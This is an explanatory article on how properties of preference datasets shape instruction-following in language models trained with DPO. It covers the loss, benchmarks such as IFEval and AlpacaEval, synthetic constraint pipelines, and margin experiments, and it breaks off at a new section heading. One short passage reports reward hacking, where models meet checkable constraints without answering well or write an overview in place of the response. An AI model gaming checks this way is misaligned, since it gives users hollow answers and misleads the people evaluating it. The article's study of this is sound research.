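# Which attributes of preference datasets shape instruction-following in language models

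## What are preference data, and what counts as following instructions?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label marking the better one. Developers train language models on these datasets late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and can produce good, mediocre and useless answers to the same request. Preference training shifts the model towards the good ones. Part of its appeal is that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out.

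Most research on preference training has focused on algorithms. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) notes that the literature often leaves implicit how the data are constructed, and *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual design of preference datasets largely heuristic. The latter is one of the studies that keep the algorithm fixed and change the data to learn which properties of the preference pairs make a model better at following instructions. Most of these experiments use models of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the results may not carry over to much larger models.

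### One preference pair

The pair below is an invention, but its four requirements belong to types that Kim and colleagues used in their training prompts.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Write a short notice about a library's new opening hours. Put the second sentence entirely in capital letters, begin the third sentence with the word "bring", use exactly three exclamation marks, and include exactly one pair of parentheses. |
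| Response A | The library has new hours! WE NOW OPEN AT EIGHT! Bring a friend (and a book)! |
| Response B | The library has new hours! We now open at eight every weekday. Bring a friend and a book. |
| Label | A is better than B |

Response A is the chosen response and response B the rejected one. Each requirement is a verifiable constraint, meaning that a short program, called the verifier, can check it. A meets all four constraints, while B meets only the one about the word "bring". Kim and colleagues score a response by the share of the prompt's constraints it meets, so A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.25. These scores determine which response is labeled chosen. In other datasets, the label comes from a person or from another model that rates the answers. "Chosen" is relative, so a response that met two of four constraints could be the chosen one if its partner met none.

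### Supervised fine-tuning and reward models

The simplest way to train on this pair ignores response B. A language model assigns a probability to any response by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, adjusts the parameters to minimise

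$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. After SFT on response A, the model is more likely to write that notice and, with luck, others that respect their constraints. But the loss contains no hint of why A is a good response. The capital letters that satisfy the prompt get the same treatment as the word "library".

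A reward model learns from both responses. It is a second network, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. To connect rewards with labels, researchers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

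Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead for the chosen response gives 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the procedure as complex and often unstable, since it involves several networks and requires generating new text throughout training.

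### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result. If the aim is to maximise reward minus the drift penalty, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

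$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for the chosen and the rejected response and disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, yields the DPO loss:

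$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model that training starts from. The fraction compares the current probability of a response with its probability at the start, and its logarithm $h(y)$, the log-ratio, is positive if the response has become more likely. Dividing by the reference matters because raw probabilities also depend on irrelevant factors such as length, and a long response is almost always less probable than a short one. The number β controls how far the model must move before the loss on a pair becomes small. At β = 0.1 the two log-ratios must differ by about 29 for the sigmoid function σ to reach 0.95, whereas at β = 0.5 a difference of about 6 is enough, so a larger β keeps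 the model closer to the reference.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, response A has a log-ratio of +2 and response B has one of −3. The model now gives A about 7.4 times its original probability and B about a twentieth. The log-ratios differ by 5, which β scales down to 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69, so the model has improved on this pair. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, although A would then be less likely than when training began. The DPO loss falls as the gap between the log-ratios widens, and training can widen that gap entirely by making the rejected response, B, less likely.

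### Why the data could matter

The gradient of the loss shows what a single pair does to the model. Writing $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for β times the log-ratio of a response, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

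Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the term with $y_w$ raises the probability of the chosen response and the term with $y_l$ lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales both terms, and it is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. In the worked example it is σ(−0.5), or 0.38. If the log-ratios were swapped, with B at +2 and A at −3, it would be 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

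"Ranking" here means ranking relative to the reference model, so every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the first step, whether the difference between its responses is obvious or subtle. The weights separate later, as the model learns some distinctions faster than others. The formula doesn't include the quality scores. A pair scored 1.0 against 0.25 enters the loss in the same form as a pair scored 1.0 against 0.75, or a pair with the wrong label. Response quality can therefore affect the trained model only through which texts the pair makes more or less likely, and how quickly the model learns to tell them apart.

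Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO raises a response's probability if the data favour it over its alternatives more often than the current model predicts, and lowers the probability if the data favour it less often. A response that wins 70 percent of its comparisons can thus become less probable if the model already predicts that it will win 90 percent. They also prove that DPO leaves the probability of an excellent response unchanged if no such response occurs in the data. That result is best read as an idealisation, because a real network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others. Without this effect, training on a few thousand prompts would be of little use for new ones.

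### Two meanings of instruction-following

In one sense, a model follows instructions if it does exactly what the prompt specifies. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark to measure this. IFEval uses 25 types of constraint that a program can check, including word counts, required keywords, a ban on commas and output in a given language. It leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because they have no clear standard. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one of the 25 types of constraint.

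IFEval checks only the verifiable constraints in a prompt. One of its prompts is a request for the name of the person who built the first artificial ice rink, with the place and the year, in fewer than 487 words. IFEval checks only the word limit, so a response under the limit would pass even if it gave the wrong name.

Zhou and colleagues report accuracy per constraint and per prompt, where a response counts only if it meets every constraint. They score responses with both a strict check and a loose one. The loose check tries eight versions of each response, for instance without asterisks or without the opening line, and accepts the response if any version passes. This avoids failing an answer only because it opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it also lets through some responses that should fail.

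Kim and colleagues use a similar pair of measures. Their hard score is the percentage of responses that meet all the constraints in the prompt, and their soft score is the percentage of all constraints met. Response B in the library example would count as 0 on the hard score and 25 percent on the soft. The gap between the two scores widens quickly as prompts include more constraints. Before Kim and colleagues trained it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a hard score of 71.7 and a soft score of 80.1 on IFEval, but 7.3 and 64.4 on their own test prompts with six constraints. If the model met each constraint independently 64.4 percent of the time, its hard score would be roughly the same, since 0.644 to the sixth power is 0.07. A model can therefore have a low hard score on a difficult test even though it meets most of the constraints.

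The hard score also gives a first measure of what rejected responses contribute. In one comparison, Kim and colleagues ran SFT on the chosen responses alone and raised the IFEval score from 71.7 to 74.8. DPO, which also used the rejected responses, raised it to 78.7. The gap was larger on their own four-constraint prompts, where SFT raised the score from 27.8 to 28.2 and DPO raised it to 36.7. The two methods used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, so the gap is not purely an effect of the rejected responses, but DPO scored higher in every configuration they compared.

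In the other sense, a model follows instructions well if people like its answers to ordinary requests. AlpacaEval 2 approximates this with an LLM judge, a language model that compares responses. In the procedure described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 requests typical of what users type into a chatbot. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo sees the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, which is 50 percent for a model judged equal to the baseline.

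The judge strongly favors longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues instructed the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9 percent, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3 percent. They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model answered, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. After this correction, the same changes in instructions moved the win rate only between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

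A dataset can improve a model in one sense and not in the other. In the library notice example, Response B breaks three of the four constraints, but a judge of general helpfulness could reasonably pick it because it tells readers which days the library opens early.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) sampled two responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of many real user prompts, used a leading reward model called Skywork to pick the better one, and trained Qwen on the resulting pairs with DPO. Qwen's AlpacaEval results improved strongly, but its strict per-prompt accuracy on IFEval fell from 72.5 to 68.0. Loose accuracy rose slightly, from 75.0 to 75.8, which suggests that much of the drop in strict accuracy came from formatting and from opening or closing remarks. When the labels came instead from checklists of each prompt's requirements, strict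 accuracy held at 72.6 and loose accuracy rose to 77.3, but AlpacaEval results improved much less than with Skywork.

A model trained to meet requirements can do so without answering the request well. In early trials with checklists, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, and the researchers had to add a general requirement that it address the request directly. In three matched comparisons in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards met more constraints than their DPO-trained counterparts but gave worse answers. High constraint scores may also not carry over to new constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tested models on IFBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar constraints, and found that most overfit to a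 small set of constraints.

### The attributes of a preference dataset

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, divide a preference dataset into its prompts, its response pairs and its annotations. They used plain DPO throughout, and better choices in all three parts together raised the average over their benchmarks by 5.3 points. Within these parts, researchers have studied seven attributes:

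- the margin, which is the difference in quality score between the chosen and the rejected response;
- absolute quality, or how good a response is by itself, whatever its partner;
- shared text, in particular whether both responses begin with the same words;
- the source of the responses, which may be the model in training or someone else;
- the difficulty of the prompts, for example how many constraints each contains;
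- the variety of the prompts, in their tasks and in their constraints;
- the source of the labels, which may be a program, a reward model, an LLM judge or a person.

On-policy responses come from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts), while off-policy responses come from other models or people. An off-policy response may be better than anything the model would write, but Song notes that the model is then trained on text it is unlikely to generate.

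The attributes are hard to separate. On a prompt with four constraints, the margin is widest when the chosen response meets all four and the rejected response meets none, so maximizing the margin also determines the absolute quality of both. Replacing a model's own answers with those of a stronger model changes their source and usually their quality. Kim and colleagues generated synthetic prompts with constraints that a program could check, so that they could vary one attribute while holding another constant.

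## How do synthetic instructions let researchers test one attribute at a time?

Two ordinary preference datasets usually differ in several ways at once. He and colleagues warn that a gain researchers credit to better annotation may come from an unmeasured change in the prompts or the quality of the responses. Synthetic prompts with verifiable constraints remove much of this ambiguity because researchers can compose the prompts themselves, take every response from one model and compute the labels.

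### A pool of models and a judge

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses an older but still common design in which many models answer prompts and a strong model judges the answers. It takes 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, draws four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then receives the four responses together, scores each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and writes a reason for every score.

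In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned these scores into preference pairs. They used the response with the highest mean score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They did this instead of always rejecting the lowest-scored response because random selection gave more variety and made the training task harder. Researchers still use the roughly 61,000 resulting training pairs, for instance in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

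Suppose GPT-4 wrote the chosen response in one of these pairs and Alpaca-7B wrote the rejected one. The chosen response scores higher, but it probably also differs in length, layout, vocabulary and factual knowledge. DPO trains on whole texts, so the model learns from all these differences at once. Cui and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and included several sizes of the same model series, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad responses.

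This weakens the link between style and quality but doesn't remove it. He and colleagues used a version of the same design with 17 open models and scores from 0 to 9. Fifteen of the models averaged between 6.1 and 7.1, while Phi-3-mini averaged 3.6. Its responses also averaged 589 tokens, compared with 432 for the top-scoring model. Since margins of zero and one were the most common in this dataset, anyone who selects wide margins will probably collect many pairs in which Phi-3-mini wrote the rejected response. An experiment on wide margins would then partly test the effect of teaching a model not to write like Phi-3-mini.

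The scores are noisy. In a sample of 400 comparisons, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 59.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among win, tie and loss. The annotators agreed with one another about as often, so replacing GPT-4 with a single person would not have helped much. Human annotators disagree partly because the people who collect their labels often leave the criteria open, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out. Two annotators can then prefer different responses for equally defensible reasons.

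Careful sampling can make the older design more informative. He et al. kept the prompts and responses fixed while they changed the scoring method, and when they compared sources of responses, they gave every dataset the same distribution of margins. Their experiments cover open-ended requests, which is an advantage over methods that check answers with programs. But the quantity they hold constant is a score from another language model, so it reflects that model's biases and errors.

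### From generated tasks to checkable constraints

Controlled experiments need thousands of prompts, and people write prompts slowly. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write them. They started with 175 handwritten tasks and repeatedly prompted the model to write new ones, each time showing it eight examples, six written by people and two generated in earlier rounds. They kept a new task only if its word overlap with every existing task was below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3 also wrote the answers, and the process yielded 52,445 instructions.

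An expert who checked 200 instructions generated by GPT-3 judged that 92 percent described a valid task but only 58 percent came with an acceptable answer. Because GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at solving them, this result favors using a model to generate the prompts and something more reliable to assess the responses.

In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) added control over which skills each prompt requires. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for topics that come up in chatbot requests and the skills each topic calls for. Then they drew two skills at random and had the model write a request that needs both, along with an answer. A list of 500 skills allows about 125,000 such pairs, so the prompts vary widely without anyone planning their content. SFT on 4,000 examples gave the base version of Llama-3-8B a length-controlled win rate of 42.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2,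 compared with 22.9 percent for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The data cost less than 600 dollars.

Kaur and colleagues wanted to build a good training set, and their comparisons do not always isolate a cause. In one comparison, Mistral-7B reached a win rate of 27.0 percent after SFT on 1,000 single-skill examples and 10.1 percent after SFT on 1,000 examples from the older Alpaca dataset. The two sets differed both in their prompts and in which version of GPT-4 wrote the answers. Skills such as "critical thinking and communication" are also less suited to experiments because no program can check whether a response shows them.

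Kim and colleagues kept the random combinations and replaced the skills with 23 verifiable constraints. The grouping below is for convenience.

| Group | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Wording | an alliteration of a given length; keywords in a given order; a required sentence; a required opening sentence; a given first word for one sentence |
| Length | a limit on words per sentence; sentences that grow steadily longer; a maximum word length; a minimum or maximum number of long words |
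| Letters and punctuation | capital vowels; a capital at the start of every word; one sentence in capitals; no periods; a number of exclamation marks; a number of parentheses; quotation marks around the last sentence |
| Layout | a number of bold words; a number of italic words; labeled parts; numbered headings; placeholders in curly brackets; a second, improved version after a divider; a "TL;DR" summary at the end |

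### The five steps of the pipeline

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct does all the writing in the pipeline, and no person checks the output.

1. **Strip the seed prompts.** The model removes the constraints from existing prompts, such as those of IFEval. A request for a 300-word essay on school uniforms without commas would become a request for an essay on school uniforms.
2. **Generate new base prompts.** The model sees a few stripped prompts as examples and writes 20 new ones at a time, much as in *Self-Instruct*.
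3. **Remove near-duplicates.** A small embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The dot product of two vectors measures how similar the prompts are, and new prompts that come too close to a seed or to one another drop out.
4. **Draw constraints and fill in their parameters.** The pipeline picks four, five or six constraints at random from those that do not contradict each other. It sets simple parameters at random, such as the length of an alliteration. Llama writes the parameters that depend on the topic, such as a sentence that the response must contain.
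5. **Rewrite everything as one prompt.** Llama merges the base prompt, the constraints and the parameters into a single request in ordinary language.

This produced 15,900 prompts with four constraints, 15,739 with five and 15,559 with six, a total the paper gives as about 48,000. Prompts average 71 words with four constraints and 98 with six. Before any exclusions for conflict, 23 constraints allow 8,855 sets of four and 100,947 sets of six, so most combinations appear in only a few prompts, if any.

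Two types of constraint can be compatible and still produce an unreasonable prompt, because their parameters interact. One prompt from Kim and colleagues, for a story about a boy lost in a shopping mall, combines constraints that a response can meet but hardly anyone would ask for. The story must include at least seven words of 12 or more characters but none longer than 12, so it needs at least seven words of exactly 12 characters. The prompt also provides a 26-word opening sentence and requires every sentence to be longer than the one before, so the fifth sentence, which must begin with "shouting", needs at least 30 words.

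*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) handles such interactions between constraints while sampling their parameters. For example, if a prompt already requires at least N paragraphs, a later constraint cannot limit the response to fewer than 10 × N words. If no permitted value exists, the procedure rejects the new constraint and draws another.

Similar pipelines now supply data for other kinds of training. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) combines one to six constraints from a list of 26 types for reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, uses 37 constraint types to make pre-training documents. It excludes 13 pairs of types that conflict, such as two different requirements for the first word.

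### Scoring one response

Another prompt from Kim and colleagues asks for a motivational speech for a high school graduation and sets five constraints. The response below is invented, and its bold words stand for words inside HTML bold tags.

Graduates, you did it! Four years ago you arrived with maps and nerves. You studied, failed, and tried again, and your teachers and families noticed. Today you leave with friends and stories!

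| Constraint | What the response contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalize the vowels | ordinary capitalization | 0 |
| Bold seven words | six bold words | 0 |
| Begin the sixth sentence with "today" | "Today you leave" | 1 |
| Use exactly three exclamation marks | three exclamation marks | 1 |
| End with "TL;DR" and a one-sentence summary | a final line of that form | 1 |

The response meets three of the five constraints, so it scores 0.6. In symbols, the score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the set of constraints $C$ is

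$$R(y \mid x, C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} V(y \mid x, c),$$

where the verifier $V$ returns 1 if the response meets constraint $c$ and 0 if it does not. Every constraint has the same weight, and near misses earn nothing. Six bold words count for as little as none.

### From 64 responses to preference pairs

To obtain pairs by rejection sampling, Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, write 64 responses to each prompt. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are and so gives varied responses. For a prompt with five constraints, the scores might look like this:

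| Constraints met | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of responses (invented) | 2 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 2 |

The researchers then require the chosen response to meet exactly *c* constraints and the rejected one exactly *r*, and they use no response in more than one pair. The prompt in the table can supply up to nine pairs when *c* = 4 and *r* = 1, and two when *c* = 5 and *r* = 2.

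In all these pairs, the same model wrote both responses and the same program labeled them, so only a few settings are left to vary. Moving from (4, 1) to (4, 2) and (4, 3) narrows the margin without changing the quality of the chosen response. Moving from (4, 1) to (5, 2) improves both responses but keeps the margin at three constraints. From such comparisons, Kim and colleagues found that the margin mattered more than absolute quality. They also varied prompt difficulty by changing the number of constraints, and used Monte Carlo Tree Search as a second way to make pairs, in which both responses begin with the same text.

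The first limit on this control is that the margin is *c* − *r*, so researchers can't change *c*, *r* or the margin alone. Moving from (4, 1) to (4, 3), for example, narrows the margin and also improves the rejected response. Only a comparison of several settings can show which of these two changes matters.

The prompts may also differ between settings. Kim and colleagues gave the datasets in each comparison the same size and number of distinct prompts, but not necessarily the same prompts. Pairs with *c* = 5 exist only for prompts on which the model met all five constraints at least once in 64 attempts, and these are probably the easier prompts. The results of a test of absolute quality could therefore partly reflect prompt difficulty. Matching on the score also does not control for response length or for which constraints a response meets.

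When researchers compare difficulty levels, they can hold the margin constant in constraints, as Kim and colleagues did, or in score, but not in both. A margin of three constraints is 0.75 of the score on a prompt with four constraints and 0.5 on a prompt with six.

### The training setup and a check that it works

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO for one pass through each dataset. They tested the trained models on IFEval and on three harder sets of about 500 prompts each, with four, five and six constraints per prompt, respectively. The harder sets came from the same pipeline but used IFEval's constraints instead of the 23 used in training. Each model wrote 16 responses per test prompt, and the reported score is the average across them.

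Before comparing datasets, the researchers needed to check that preference training on this data taught the model anything. They ran SFT on the chosen responses and DPO on the full pairs in four configurations, which combined training prompts of four or five constraints with pairs from rejection sampling or tree search. The chosen responses met four constraints, and the rejected ones met one, two or three. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every constraint in the prompt, as a range over the four configurations.

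| Test set | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.7 | 73.3–74.8 | 78.5–80.0 |
| Four constraints | 27.8 | 28.2–29.7 | 36.7–39.3 |
| Five constraints | 14.2 | 13.5–15.1 | 20.2–22.6 |
| Six constraints | 7.3 | 6.7–7.7 | 13.4–15.9 |

SFT hardly changed the scores on the harder tests, while DPO roughly doubled the score on prompts with six constraints. SFT may have had little effect because the chosen responses were sampled from the model itself, so it was learning to imitate text that it already produces some of the time.

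The training constraints do not appear in the tests, so the model did more than memorize them. However, some closely resemble the test constraints. IFEval requires placeholders in square brackets, while the training prompts require them in curly brackets. IFEval also requires two responses separated by asterisks, and one training constraint requires two versions separated by a divider. The tests therefore show that the skill transfers to similar constraints.

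Small differences between the scores deserve caution because Kim and colleagues report one score for each dataset, without an error range. Scores also vary between comparisons, so differences within one comparison are more informative. Rejection sampling on prompts with five constraints, with *c* = 4 and *r* = 1, led to IFEval scores of 76.6, 79.0 and 79.5 in three comparisons, presumably because the datasets differed in size.

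They also varied the number of responses per prompt from 4 to 64. The trained models improved with more samples up to about 32, but beyond that the gains leveled off and sometimes reversed. More samples help at first because they make it more likely that a prompt has a response good enough to be the chosen one, and so can be used. If 2 percent of a model's responses to a prompt are good enough, 4 samples include at least one of them 8 percent of the time, 32 samples 48 percent and 64 samples 73 percent. But the prompts that become usable only at 64 samples tend to be those on which the model almost always fails, and the model may learn less from them.

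### What a program can check

A program always gives the same response the same score, at almost no cost. A margin of two means that one response satisfies two more constraints than the other, whereas the meaning of a two-point margin from an LLM judge depends on the judge and how it uses the scale. The (*c*, *r*) comparisons require this precision.

Exact scores can still be wrong, so Zhou and colleagues added a loose check to IFEval. They also acknowledge that very few instructions are fully verifiable. They had a model remove illogical prompts from the benchmark, then checked and edited the rest by hand. Manual review is feasible for 541 prompts but would hardly be feasible for 48,000.

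Several of the prompts printed in Kim and colleagues would have benefited from such editing. One asks for exactly six parentheses, which could mean three pairs or six. Another asks for two versions of a text separated by six plus signs, although the definition of that constraint specifies dashes. If the program checks for dashes, a response that follows the prompt will fail. The same prompt also gives an opening sentence in ordinary lettering and asks for all vowels to be capitalized, so a response can satisfy both only if the check of the opening ignores case. These errors probably do limited harm to comparisons between datasets, since the same program labels all of them, but they do mean that some pairs reward the model for the wrong thing.

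Some requirements look easy to check but are hard to check with code. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) gives the example of a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each. Counting words is easy, but the program must first find the titles, which responses may present in many ways. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) has a language model write a separate checking function for each constraint, so the method can cover constraints that no one has programmed in advance. Each function must pass at least five of six test cases. A language model also writes the test cases, so the same misunderstanding of the constraint could appear in both the function and its tests.

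A larger limitation is that the program, like IFEval, checks only the stated constraints. The graduation speech above would still score 0.6 if it had nothing to do with graduation, and the chosen response in a pair from rejection sampling may not be the better speech. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work train reward models to score more abstract requirements, such as whether a response stays on topic.

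Their prompts are also unlike most of what people type into a chatbot, since few users want every vowel capitalized. Newer pipelines try to correct this. *ScopeIF* (2026) instructs the model that writes its prompts to add only constraints that are natural, practical and suited to the request. This makes the prompts more realistic, but many practical requirements concern tone or content, which code cannot judge. *STAIF* (2026) therefore uses code to check only the hard constraints. For the soft ones, it trains on preference pairs whose rejected responses were generated by a model to fall short of those constraints.

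## How far apart should the chosen and rejected responses be?

The margin between the two library notices, the difference in their scores, is three constraints, or 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Plausible intuitions favor both wide and narrow margins between the chosen and rejected responses. A wide margin gives a clear signal, because the label is almost certainly right and the chosen response does several things well that the rejected one does badly. A narrow margin teaches finer distinctions, which the model may not have learned yet. However, if the two responses differed only in whether they used two or three exclamation marks, the pair would teach the model only how many exclamation marks to use.

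Two responses sampled independently from the same model differ in most of their words, so a narrow pair, in which the chosen response meets just one more constraint, usually has one relevant difference among hundreds of irrelevant ones. Training on narrow pairs with DPO can also push the model towards failing a constraint. On a prompt with four constraints, a response that meets three is chosen over one that meets two, even if it fails a constraint that the rejected response meets.

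### Margins counted in constraints

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the score gap between chosen and rejected responses by keeping the chosen response's score fixed and improving the rejected responses, in datasets of equal size. The table shows their results with rejection sampling as the percentage of responses that met every constraint.

| Constraints in training prompt | Met by chosen | Met by rejected | Margin | IFEval | Six-constraint test |
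|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 79.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 77.4 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 74.1 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 76.3 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 74.1 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 72.4 | 9.5 |
| Before training | – | – | – | 71.7 | 7.3 |

With four constraints, narrowing the margin from three to one cut the gain on IFEval from 7.5 points to 2.4. On the harder tests, scores were almost equal at margins of three and two and dropped only at a margin of one. With five constraints, the scores fell each time the margin narrowed.

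Other runs in the same experiment help separate the effect of the margin from that of the rejected responses' quality. When the rejected responses met two of four constraints, using chosen responses that met all four instead of three raised the IFEval score from 74.6 to 77.4. Widening the margin by improving the chosen responses therefore also helped, although the better chosen responses may themselves explain some of the gain.

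Equal dataset size makes an experiment fair, but it may put narrow-margin pairs at a disadvantage if they are easier to collect. Kim and colleagues trained on the same three combinations again when they studied shared openings. Training on pairs with a margin of three gave the same score as before, to two decimals, while narrower pairs gave higher scores than before. This is probably because pairs with a margin of three were the scarcest, and the researchers had to cut the other datasets to the same size in the first test. With pairs from tree search, the IFEval scores for margins of three, two and one were 79.5, 77.8 and 75.7 in the first test and 79.5, 79.7 and 79.6 in the second. With rejection sampling, scores still fell as the margin narrowed, from 79.2 to 76.7. A developer who can use every pair that sampling produces may therefore lose less from narrow margins than the table suggests.

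### Mixing wide and narrow margins

If wide pairs give a clear signal and narrow ones teach detail, a mixture might do both. Kim and colleagues started with pairs made by tree search, in which the chosen response met four constraints and the rejected response met one. They then replaced some of the rejected responses with better ones, keeping the dataset the same size.

| Constraints met by rejected responses | IFEval, 4-constraint training | Six-constraint test, 4-constraint training | IFEval, 5-constraint training | Six-constraint test, 5-constraint training |
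|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 78.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 or 2 | 79.8 | 15.2 | 78.5 | 14.4 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 80.0 | 15.9 | 78.5 | 15.3 |

Mixing pairs with different gaps between the chosen and rejected responses raised scores on both IFEval and the six-constraint test when the training prompts had four constraints. With five constraints, the IFEval score fell slightly, while the six-constraint score fell and then rose. In two other series, which also mixed chosen responses of different quality, adding the pairs with the smallest gaps lowered the IFEval score by 0.2 and 1.1 points.

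These differences are small compared with the variation between datasets of the same description. On prompts with four constraints, tree-search pairs in which the chosen response met all four and the rejected response met one gave an IFEval score of 78.5 here and 79.5 in the margin test. That one-point difference is about as large as most of the gains from mixing. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that a mixture often performs best, but they call the detailed results "somewhat mixed". The safer reading is that including some narrow pairs in a dataset with plenty of wide ones does little harm, which is useful when wide pairs are scarce.

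### Margins scored by a judge

He and colleagues asked the same question about open-ended requests. They started with the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, a version of Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each prompt, they collected four responses from this model and four from others in their pool of 17. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response individually from 0 to 9. They grouped the pairs by score margin (1, 2 to 3, and 4 or more), balanced the group sizes, and trained a model on each group. Their experiments used 30,000 pairs.

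The middle group did best. Averaged over the benchmarks, it beat the narrow group by 1.29 points and the wide group by 5.42. On AlpacaEval 2, it led the narrow group by 3.35 points and the wide group by 7.42. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests for which an LLM judge assesses the responses, it led the narrow group by only 0.2 points but the wide group by 11.8. The groups ranked in the same order when the researchers replaced the judge with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

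In this study, then, margins that were too wide did more harm than margins that were too narrow, the opposite of Kim's finding. He et al. attribute the result to noise in narrow pairs and overfitting on wide ones, but they tested neither explanation directly. The gain from choosing moderate margins may also be modest. When they added their recommendations one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs, restricting the margin raised the average from 42.15 to 42.60, less than most of the other changes. In that test, they compared moderate margins with an ordinary mixture of margins, which contains few extreme pairs to begin with.

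### Is the worst response a good rejected response?

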